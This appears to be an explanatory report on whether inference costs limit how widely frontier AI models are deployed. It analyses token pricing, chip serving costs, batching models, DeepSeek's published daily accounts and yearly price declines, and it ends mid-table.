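# Do inference costs limit how widely advanced AI models are deployed?

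## The question and the possible limits on deployment

Inference is the computing that an artificial intelligence model does each time somebody uses it. Every answer from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude takes up time on expensive chips. Economists and AI companies want to know whether this recurring expense limits how widely frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, are deployed, or whether something else does.

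Prices for AI-generated text have roughly halved from their peaks earlier in 2026, according to two indexes compared in *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with how sellers and buyers were behaving late in the year. Anthropic barred paying subscribers from running its Claude model through a popular outside tool, as *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* reported (Tangermann, 2026). Companies also complain about their AI bills, a complaint that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the fairest criticism of AI so far, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Meanwhile, the cost of renting AI chips has risen, as *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* described (Phillips, 2026).

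### Tokens, bills and costs

AI companies measure use in tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that providers bill for. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word.

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model before anyone uses it. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for training once and for inference with every use. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) sets out the arithmetic, which in its simplest form is

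$$\text{lifetime computing} = \kappa N D + \rho N Q.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text, and $Q$ is the number of tokens the model writes for users over its life. The constants $\kappa$ and $\rho$ are the arithmetic operations per parameter per token for training and inference respectively, conventionally about 6 and 2. Because training takes about three times as many operations per token, inference uses more operations in total once the model has written more than three times as many tokens as it trained on. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point after writing about 45 trillion. This estimate is crude because it ignores memory and the gains from processing many requests together.

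The two expenses also trade off against each other. A developer can train a small model on far more text than its size calls for, so that it matches a bigger model and costs less to run. The extra training pays for itself once lifetime output passes

$$Q^* = \frac{\kappa}{\rho} \cdot \frac{nd - ND}{N - n},$$

where $n$ and $d$ are the parameters and training tokens of the small model, and $N$ and $D$ those of the large one. This is the additional training work divided by the saving on each token.

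A single request shows how the billing works. Suppose somebody pastes a 3,000-word document into Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, and asks for a summary. The document is about 4,000 tokens of input. The model writes 1,600 tokens of reasoning, which the user may never see, and then a 300-word summary of 400 tokens. Providers bill the reasoning as output, so the output is 2,000 tokens. At the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the bill is:

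- reading: 4,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = 3.2 cents
- writing: 2,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = 8 cents
- total: 11.2 cents

A follow-up question about the same document costs less. With prompt caching, the provider stores text that the model has already processed, so rereading those 4,000 tokens costs 0.08 cents instead of 3.2 cents, excluding any storage charge. The choice of model matters even more. OpenAI charges business customers $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, one of its small models. At those prices, the same token counts would cost 0.14 cents, an eightieth of the Fable bill. But OpenAI warns that models divide text into tokens differently and write different amounts of reasoning, so the counts would vary and a lower price per token may not mean a lower total cost.

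Eleven cents is a small price for a summary that somebody needs. The cost adds up for an agent, a model that works on a task by calling itself and external tools over many steps. A hundred requests of this size cost $11.20.

These figures are all prices. The serving cost is what the provider spends on computing to answer the request, and outsiders seldom see it. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) objected that the documents Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing gave neither the number of tokens it processed nor the cost per token. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product, which here are mostly serving cost. If the summary cost Anthropic 5.6 cents in computing (an invented number), its gross margin on the request would be 50%.

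The cost of serving a token isn't fixed either. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays once the capacity arrives, whether or not customers fill it. The cost per token therefore depends on utilisation, the share of rented chips' time or capacity used for paid work. Tokens from a chip that works half the day cost about twice as much as tokens from one that works around the clock.

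### What "widely deployed" can mean

Possible measures of deployment include the number of people who use a model, the amount of work it does in tokens or finished tasks, and the share of all AI use that goes to the best model available rather than a cheaper one.

These measures can easily diverge. A firm that uses a thousand agents to rewrite its software adds almost nothing to the number of users, but it may consume more tokens than many thousands of people who each ask a chatbot one question a day. A provider that moves its free users from a frontier model to a small one may gain users overall while the frontier model loses most of its users. Using a cheaper model isn't always a sacrifice, and Anthropic recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5, not Fable, for most everyday work. Still, with an eightyfold gap in price between models, serving cost could plausibly have little effect on how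 many people use AI but a large effect on how many use the best models.

### When a constraint binds

Many factors limit deployment, so it is useful to identify the binding constraint, the one whose loosening would increase use the most.

Economists who study poor countries have developed this idea. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argue against giving governments long lists of reforms. In their model, each obstacle $j$ has a multiplier $\lambda_j$, the direct gain in welfare from easing that obstacle slightly, which is zero when the obstacle does not bind. They advise a government to start with the obstacle that has the largest $\lambda$, which may not be the largest obstacle. For example, if a country's businesses see nothing worth investing in, abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do next to nothing.

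They compare Brazil with El Salvador, two countries that saved little and grew slowly. A shortage of savings was a fair explanation for Brazil's slow growth but not for El Salvador's. Brazil had borrowed abroad to its limit and, at one point in the late 1990s, was paying savers real overnight interest of more than 30%. El Salvador paid some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted and were lending to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money, investment did not rise, because domestic saving fell by nearly the same amount.

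A scarce thing is a binding constraint only if people would pay a high price for more of it and would use it. Hausmann, quoted in the forum post *what do people make of growth diagnostics*, compares growth diagnostics to a differential diagnosis, in which each set of constraints produces its own symptoms. Expensive tokens do not prove that cost limits AI deployment, just as low savings did not prove that a lack of savings limited El Salvador's growth.

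### Four possible limits, and a rival view

**Serving cost may exceed what buyers will pay.** Providers can't sell below cost forever, so serving cost sets a minimum long-run price. If a task takes a dollar of computing but is worth only 50 cents to the customer, the customer won't pay for it. The WiNGPT Team (2025), a group at the health-software company Winning Health, argues in *Beyond Benchmarks* that models at the top of academic rankings often cost too much per use to deploy on a large scale. The team describes an "impossible trinity" of quality, performance and cost that every deployment has to balance.

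**There may be too few chips at any price.** *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. But a model in high demand needs thousands of them in specialised data centres. Companies book capacity a year or more ahead, so a provider that has underestimated demand either cannot get more for next month or must pay well above its long-term contract rates.

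**Adoption may be slow for reasons other than price.** A hospital may keep its records in systems that AI models can't access. A law firm may worry about confidentiality, and a manager may not have worked out which tasks to give to a model. Halving the price of tokens would do little to increase adoption in any of these cases.

**The developer may restrict the model on purpose.** Anthropic lists Claude Mythos 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same prices it charged for Fable 5.1, but marks Mythos as in "limited availability". Price therefore cannot explain the difference in access. OpenAI likewise sells GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a model for the life sciences, only to organisations it has approved. A developer can also restrict only some uses of a model. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can use Fable 5.2, but when its safeguards flag a question about biology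 or cybersecurity, a weaker model usually answers. Anthropic says the reason is the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The rival view is that training sets the limit. The hard part is making a model good enough to be worth using, and once it exists, copies are cheap to run and use follows. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes this as roughly the industry's outlook between 2017 and 2022. It cites a training cost of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 and an estimated $100 million or more for GPT-4, and argues that inference has since become the central worry. However, a larger share of computing for inference would not refute the rival view, because a resource's share does not show whether it is scarce. For example, savings were a small share of income in both Brazil and El Salvador, which did not reveal where they were scarce.

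Training and inference also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes inference for outside customers from inference inside the laboratory, where a model's output is used to train its successor. Ord expects rapid growth in inference for customers to change the business model of frontier AI and reduce the impact of the first human-level models, since each copy would be expensive to run. Ord thinks growth inside the laboratory could go as far as a form of self-improvement, with each model helping to train a better one. Both uses draw on the same chips, so a laboratory could be short of capacity for customers because it has prioritized training.

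### The sign of each

| Possible limit | Sign | What would loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost above what buyers will pay | Use jumps when prices fall | Cheaper inference |
| Too few chips at any price | Queues and usage limits | More chips, or fewer chips per token |
| Slow adoption for other reasons | Idle capacity and unused licences | Time, staff training, better software around the model |
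| Restriction by the developer | Developers withhold models that customers would pay for | A change of policy, or better safeguards |
| Training (the rival view) | Use jumps when a better model appears, and hardly moves when an old one gets cheaper | More computing for research |

Each sign is easy to confuse with something else. The average price of a token can fall because sellers cut their prices or because buyers switch to cheaper models. If buyers switch, total use may rise sharply while the frontier model loses customers, so a fair test tracks the price and use of the same model. It also has to separate use from spending, because revenue stays the same if the price halves and use doubles. Phillips stresses that investors care about revenue, but tokens are the better measure of deployment.

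Usage limits, meaning caps on how much a customer may use a model in a given period, can also reflect either cost or a shortage of capacity. A heavy user on a flat monthly fee can cost the provider more than the fee brings in, so a cap on that user may reflect cost alone. A cap on customers who pay by the token is much better evidence of a shortage. Tangermann reports that an Anthropic manager explained the company's decision about the outside tool by saying that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". But the company moved the tool's users to billing by the token and did not turn them away, which fits a problem of cost at least as well.

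Idle chips don't necessarily mean that users are reluctant, because chips may also be idle at night or when a provider has booked too many. Unused licences are clearer evidence of slow adoption, because the employer has already paid and the employee still does not use the tool. A developer that withholds a model could be short of chips and present the shortage as caution. To tell, it would help to know whether the customers it approves can buy as much as they want.

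One of these limits can also replace another over time. Hausmann and colleagues describe how the Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade on modest reforms, until its weak institutions, which had mattered little before, led to a banking crisis. A similar shift can happen with AI. Leaving restrictions aside, let $D(p)$ be the number of tokens that buyers want at price $p$, and $K$ the number that the available chips can produce. Use is then the smaller of the two, $\min(D(p), K)$. While $D(p)$ is smaller, a price cut raises use, by a lot if cost was the obstacle and by very little if habit was. Once $D(p)$ reaches $K$, a further cut lengthens the queue without raising use.

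## What it costs to produce a token

The number of tokens a chip can generate in an hour determines the cost of serving each token and, together with the number of chips, how many tokens a provider can sell. Either could limit deployment. Chips generate far fewer tokens than their advertised arithmetic speed would allow because they spend much of their time fetching data from memory.

### One request, step by step

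A model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can process all of its tokens in parallel. For each token, it stores intermediate results that it will need again. These stored results are called the KV cache.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, which engineers call decode. In the loop described in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), the model passes the newest token through all its layers, taking everything before it into account, and produces a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one and the loop starts again. The 2,000-token summary in the earlier example takes 2,000 passes, and normally each has to wait for the one before.

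In every pass, the processor reads the model's parameters from the memory next to it. If one Nvidia H100, the chip behind most published measurements, runs Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at one byte per parameter, it has to read 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so this takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. A chip with a single user therefore spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory and can't generate more than 47 tokens a second.

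Reading is much more efficient than writing, because the chip fetches the parameters once and applies them to thousands of prompt tokens. *FengHuang* (2025) calculates that Alibaba's Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as much data per arithmetic operation when it writes as when it reads. Chip design has made the imbalance worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they read memory, rose only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026).

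This is the main reason providers charge more for output than for input. Erdil (2025) estimates in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that, at practical speeds and with short prompts, a chip uses three to five times as much of its arithmetic capacity when reading as when writing. At the Anthropic and OpenAI prices quoted earlier, output costs five times as much as input, which is at the top of that range.

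### Sharing a chip among users

The remedy for idle time is batching. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to write one token in each of many users' answers. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the time for one step is

$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B}, \frac{2Nb}{C}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes per parameter, $B$ the memory bandwidth, $b$ the number of requests in the batch and $C$ the arithmetic operations per second. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the parameters and the right-hand term is the time for arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the slower one decides.

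The two are equal at a batch of $b^* = pC/2B$, which is about 300 requests on an H100. Up to that point, serving more users adds no cost. At a rent of $2 an hour, the 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $11.80 per million tokens with one user and 4 cents with 300. Past that point, adding users makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

Real systems slow down sooner, and then the provider has to choose between cost and speed. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the WiNGPT Team ran nearly 3,000 medical tasks through one of its models on two chips. The job took 1,387 seconds with 8 requests at a time and 378 seconds with 128, so the cost fell by 73%. But each answer slowed from 31 tokens a second to 7. The team wanted at least 20 tokens a second for tools that doctors use interactively, and the largest batch that met this standard was 16 requests, which cut the cost by only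 40%.

### Long contexts and long answers

Users in a batch can share the parameters, but each conversation has its own stored context, which the chip has to reread for every token it writes. Long contexts can be as large as the parameters or larger, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

Erdil calculates the cost of reading stored context for Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral that stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chip has to read 36 gigabytes to produce each new token. At $2 per chip-hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens, and a bigger batch doesn't reduce it. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compresses its stored context to about 60 kilobytes per token, so Erdil expects it to be around six times cheaper than the Mistral model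 at low speeds.

A long answer also adds to its own context. Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, model the time to write an answer of $L$ tokens as

$$T = cL + dL^2,$$

where $c$ mostly reflects fetching the parameters and $d$ reflects rereading a context that keeps growing. They had a small Qwen model write a million tokens. It took 1.8 times as long as a straight-line projection from 131,000 tokens.

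Providers charge the same price for the last token as for the first, so a long enough answer loses money. If the provider earns $r$ per token and its machine costs $k$ per second, a request that has the machine to itself stops being profitable at

$$L = \frac{r/k - c}{d}.$$

Batching raises this length but does not remove it. Current products cap single answers well below a million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, allows 128,000, and at that length the measured time was about 24% longer than projected from short answers. Agents run into the cost of long contexts much more often than people asking a chatbot a question, because agents may work for hours and carry a long history from one request to the next.

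### The formula

All of these effects feed into one number, the tokens per second that a chip writes when it is busy. The serving cost follows:

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times \text{hourly chip rent}}{3{,}600 \times \text{tokens per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation}}.$$

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second. In full use, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.56 per million. If it has paid work only 30% of the time, the cost rises to $1.85 per million.

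By the same formula, a chip that rents for $2 an hour would need to produce about 14 tokens a second to cover its rent at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic doesn't publish Fable's speed, but 14 is far below the thousand or more per chip that good operators get from large open-weight models.

The hourly cost of a chip varies widely. In July 2026, an H100 cost a large cloud company that owned it about $1.17 an hour, according to *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, a page from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. Patil, an independent researcher, paid Microsoft's cloud service $6.98 an hour per chip for the tests in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026). With the same technical setup, that difference would make each token cost about six times as much.

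Utilisation matters even more. Patil sent requests to a server at fixed average rates and measured the cost of the output. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on one H100:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

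The setup in the cheapest row is too slow for a chatbot. Patil therefore calculated the cost of serving requests when 99% of responses must start within 0.3 seconds and later tokens must follow promptly. Across three models at two levels of numerical precision, these requirements raised the minimum cost by between 13% and 91%.

Patil's absolute figures are somewhat high because the tests switched off prompt caching and some other savings, but the shape of the curve should hold more widely. The most expensive case, an open-weight model called Mixtral running on two chips with one request a second, cost $15.25 per million output tokens, slightly more than Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company with light traffic can therefore pay more to run a free model than to use a better one from a provider that pools requests from thousands of customers.

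### Erdil's trade-off between speed and cost

The simplest version of Erdil's model assumes one chip, short prompts and a model that uses all of its parameters for every token, so it leaves out communication between chips and the stored context. It has almost no trade-off between cost and speed, since a batch of about 300 is both the cheapest and the fastest.

A second version splits the model across more chips. This shortens the time to fetch parameters, but the chips have to exchange results several times in each layer, and beyond some number of chips the resulting delays outweigh the gain. In this version the fastest possible service costs only about three times the arithmetic minimum. Erdil calls this unrealistic because it ignores the volume of data the chips exchange, which grows with the batch. Fast service needs small batches, which waste chip capacity.

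The full model includes all of these factors and assumes H100s at $2 an hour that sustain 70% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 75% of their memory bandwidth. It computes the cost of many combinations of batch size and number of chips and keeps the cheapest one for each token generation speed, which gives a curve of cost against speed.

To predict where on the curve a provider will operate, Erdil assumes that customers value a token in proportion to its speed raised to a power $\alpha$, and that providers maximise this value per dollar. The 2024 market data fit best with $\alpha$ of about 3, which means that customers would pay eight times as much for a token that arrives twice as fast. With a slightly higher value, 4, the model gives these results:

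| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Requests in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 |

OpenAI never published GPT-4's design, so that row uses an outside report from 2023. The larger Llama model has almost six times as many parameters as the smaller one, costs nearly five times as much per token and runs at little more than half the speed. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, and Google's measurements for its PaLM models fit it closely. Going from 8 billion parameters to 540 billion raised the shortest time per token from 4 milliseconds to 32.

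Erdil checked the model against the prices of companies that sell access to the same open-weight models, which is a reasonable test because competition should push those prices close to cost. In 2024 the fastest seller using Nvidia chips offered Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second for 90 cents per million tokens. In the second version of the model, this speed was within a factor of two of the maximum possible, and the price also seemed to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

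The full model did worse at first. The leading seller offered a better combination of speed and price than was possible under the model, which matched the seller only after Erdil added a technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one. Sellers do use such techniques, so the explanation is plausible. But because Erdil changed the model after it missed, the eventual fit gives it only modest support, and a mismatch with prices could come from either an error about cost or a change in profit. Its figures are best treated as right to within a factor of two or so for open-weight models, and as much less certain for frontier models.

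Later measurements support the general shape of the curve. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* ("DeepSeek R1 · Performance per dollar") reports that running DeepSeek's R1 model on a B200, the generation after the H100, cost $0.66 per million tokens at 78 tokens a second per user, $2.16 at 143 and $5.80 at 207. Serving each user 2.7 times as fast therefore cost almost nine times as much per token.

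### One day of DeepSeek's accounts

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published the computing costs and token counts of its own service for one 24-hour period. It was the company's first disclosure about its margins on inference, according to a Reuters report, *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* (Baptista, 2025). The service ran two models, V3 and R1, on an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour:

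$$226.75 \times 8 \times 24 \times \$2 = \$87{,}072.$$

On the revenue side, DeepSeek applied R1's prices to every token it had processed that day:

- input already in its cache: 342 billion tokens at $0.14 per million, about $48,000
- other input: 266 billion tokens at $0.55 per million, about $146,000
- output: 168 billion tokens at $2.19 per million, about $368,000

The total came to $562,027. The profit would be $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. As a gross margin, that is 84.5%.

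The real revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and the app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. DeepSeek didn't publish the real figure, but the chip rent of $87,072 was only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue, so one sixth of that revenue would have covered it. At half the theoretical revenue, the margin would have been 69%.

Dividing the day's whole bill by the output gives $0.52 per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the prompts. Output averaged about 1,070 tokens a second per chip across all the chips, including those that only processed prompts, so the illustrative 1,000 above is close to what a large service achieved.

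Several things made the number low. Users got only 20 to 22 tokens a second, a fraction of the speed in Erdil's table, and more than half of the input came from the cache. DeepSeek also moved servers to research and training at night, when demand was low, and left those hours out of the service's costs. Paying for the peak of 278 servers around the clock would have raised the bill by 23%. The figures also leave out staff and model training. They are good evidence that a popular, efficiently run model near the top of the open-weight field could sell for far more than its computing cost in early 2025. We can infer little from them about the cost of a larger model from a company that promises faster answers.

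### Ways to make the same model cheaper

Developers can replace an expensive model with a smaller one trained on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Several other techniques cut the cost of running the original model.

One way to lower the cost of a token is to activate only part of the model. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts and sends each token to a few of them. In DeepSeek's V3 and R1, each layer has 256 experts and a token uses 8. This greatly reduces arithmetic, but it doesn't automatically reduce the data read from memory, because different users' tokens go to different experts. If 100 requests choose independently, Erdil's formula implies that the chip still has to fetch about 96% of the experts. DeepSeek avoids this by spreading the experts over 144 chips, so each chip fetches only a few of them and still serves a very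 large batch. This saves money only if the operator has heavy traffic.

Patil found the same benefit, but smaller, on a single H100. At 8-bit precision and full utilization, a Qwen model that activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token cost $0.21 per million output tokens, compared with $0.24 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which activates all of its parameters. At 16 bits, the Llama was cheaper. Patil considers the comparison suggestive because it covers only one pair of models.

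Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits, so the chip has less data to fetch and can do arithmetic faster. Going from 16 bits to 8 raised the peak output Patil reports by 31% for the Llama model and by 69% and 74% for two mixture-of-experts models. In Erdil's model, the cost of Llama 3 70B falls from $0.70 per million tokens at 16 bits to $0.37 at 8 and $0.23 at 4. The gain depends on the chip. Patil found that Llama did worse at 8 bits than at 16 on the older A100, which lacks circuits for this 8-bit format. Rounding the numbers may also change how a model behaves, including how well it keeps its safety training.

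A third technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to draft several tokens, for example four, which a large model then checks in one pass. That pass requires about as much memory traffic as generating a single token. The large model accepts each drafted token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the large and small models assigned to it. At the first rejection, the large model draws a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. The output has exactly the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone, so there is no loss of quality.

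Erdil tested pairs of Llama models and found that the large one accepted 70% to 90% of the drafted tokens. At 80% acceptance, drafting four tokens at a time yields about three tokens per pass of the large model. Erdil then calculates, rather than measures, 66% more speed at the same cost for Llama 3 70B and double the speed for Llama 3.1 405B. A provider can keep the extra speed or use it to run bigger batches at a lower cost.

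Providers can also use separate machines for reading and writing. On a shared machine, a long new prompt can delay the answers of everyone else in the batch. Sharing also wastes capacity, because reading needs arithmetic speed while writing needs memory bandwidth, and a set-up that suits one doesn't suit the other. DeepSeek uses groups of 4 servers for reading and groups of 18 for writing.

Others could copy DeepSeek's serving system within months. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source version on 96 H100s, built by a group that develops serving software. With 2,000-token prompts, each server generating answers produced 22,300 tokens a second, compared with an average of about 14,800 in DeepSeek's live service. LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's price. That figure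 covers only the rent of the servers that generate answers, at $2 an hour per chip and in full use, so a real service would also have to pay for the servers that process prompts and for idle hours.

Newer chips have brought the largest measured gains. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips so closely that they can share a large mixture-of-experts model with little delay. SemiAnalysis compared it with the H100 on DeepSeek R1 at three speeds, using July 2026 costs for a large cloud company. At the slowest speed, a million tokens cost 8 cents on the GB200 and 59 cents on the H100. At the fastest, they cost 11 cents on the GB200 and $2.18 on the H100, about 20 times as much, although the GB200 costs only 59% more per chip per hour.

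The advantage disappears when few requests share the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compared the successor system, the GB300 NVL72, with ordinary B300 chips on agent work using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The linked system was four times cheaper at the lowest speed but about 50% more expensive at the highest, where it served roughly one request at a time. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports a similar result for small models with a single user. An H100 reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while Nvidia's much slower L4 reached 81%, so the more expensive H100 was worse value per token.

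Software can affect the cost of a token as much as the chip does. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD chips within 26 days of the model's release, though the software had barely worked in the first days. A new model can therefore cost much more to serve in its first weeks than a few months later, even on the same machines.

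## Token prices and the cost of a finished task

The cost of serving a token affects customers only through the price they pay, and "the price of AI" can mean at least three things:

- the price of a fixed level of ability, such as the cheapest way to get a given score on a science exam
- the list price per token of the best model on sale
- the cost of a finished task, which depends on the price per token and on how many tokens the model uses

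Since 2024, the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. The list price of the best model has gone both up and down. The cost of a task on the newest model has often risen, because newer models write and reread much more text.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

In November 2024 Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called the fall in token prices "LLMflation", after large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, later estimated that the price per token for the same performance was falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. But comparing prices per token makes newer models look cheaper than they are to use, because many of them write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

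*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by pricing whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The token counts come from Epoch AI's records, and the prices come from archived pages of the comparison site Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software).

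They then fitted the equation

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon,$$

where $t$ is time and the logit, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, stretches the scale so that going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how fast the price changes among models with the same score. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score, since a sensible buyer would ignore it.

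| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME (mock) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

The software result is based on 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes a rise in price. This uncertainty matters because companies use agents most heavily for software. The evidence that prices fell rapidly is much stronger for exam questions.

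How fast prices fall also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. A newly achieved ability therefore tends to start out expensive and get cheap quickly, while the price of an already cheap ability has less room to fall.

### Why it fell

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. Because competition should keep the prices of open-weight models close to cost, they treated the price trend for these models as a measure of technical progress. Dividing it by the yearly improvement in hardware (costs fall about 30% a year for the same performance) leaves the contribution of algorithms. If prices across all models fell faster than prices of open-weight models, they put the difference down to competition squeezing margins. Multiplying the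 three factors gives the total:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME (mock) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The algorithms figure is similar on both benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring, but the margins figure differs between them, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that margins may not have contributed at all. The method also relies on open-weight models selling near cost. DeepSeek's accounts suggest that they don't always do so, since R1's official price was several times its computing cost.

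"Algorithms" here includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs, and distillation into smaller models, as well as the serving techniques described earlier. So the estimate doesn't show how much of the fall came from replacing big models with small ones.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reaches a more extreme result from 2020 to 2026 price records, attributing about 104% of the reduction in cost to a productivity residual and −0.9% to hardware. The residual is whatever the measured inputs don't explain, so it probably includes price cuts that came out of profits as well as innovation. A hardware contribution near zero is hard to reconcile with the large savings that SemiAnalysis measured on Nvidia's newer chips. Even the 30% yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues use may be too low for large mixture-of-experts models, which benefit most from the newer linked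 systems. Both papers find that software and model design mattered more than chips.

### The list price of the best model

Du also looked at whether prices fall at the same rate throughout the market. The paper sorts 62 historical prices into economy models (under $0.50 per million input tokens), mid-range models ($0.50 to $5) and flagships (over $5), and fits an exponential decline to each group:

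$$P(t) = P_0 e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

The price halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. The fitted half-life for flagships was 3.59 years, but the curve explained only 3% of the variation, so Du concludes that flagship prices do not decline steadily.

That conclusion may be right, but the method nearly guarantees it. Because Du defines a flagship by its price, a leading model whose price drops below $5 leaves the group and can't lower the trend. The classification is also inconsistent, since Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship but then uses it as the starting point of the mid-range decline.

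Du attributes this to the premium buyers pay for reasoning models, which on average are priced at 31.5 times other models. The four quarterly figures behind that average are 83, 19, 0.5 and 23. The 0.5 comes from the quarter in which DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. The figures vary too much for the average to represent a typical premium, but R1's low price is good evidence that much of o1's price was margin.

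Following one company's top model is more informative. Anthropic's *Pricing* still lists Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* announced Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 and $50, twice the price of Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 followed in November at $8 and $40. The best Claude model on general sale therefore costs about half as much as its 2025 equivalent but 60% more than Opus 4.8.

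OpenAI's prices have ended up in the same place. OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, its largest model. Eight days after Anthropic's cut, it released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai. The two companies now match at three levels of their ranges, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output | Rereading cached text |
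|---|---|---|---|
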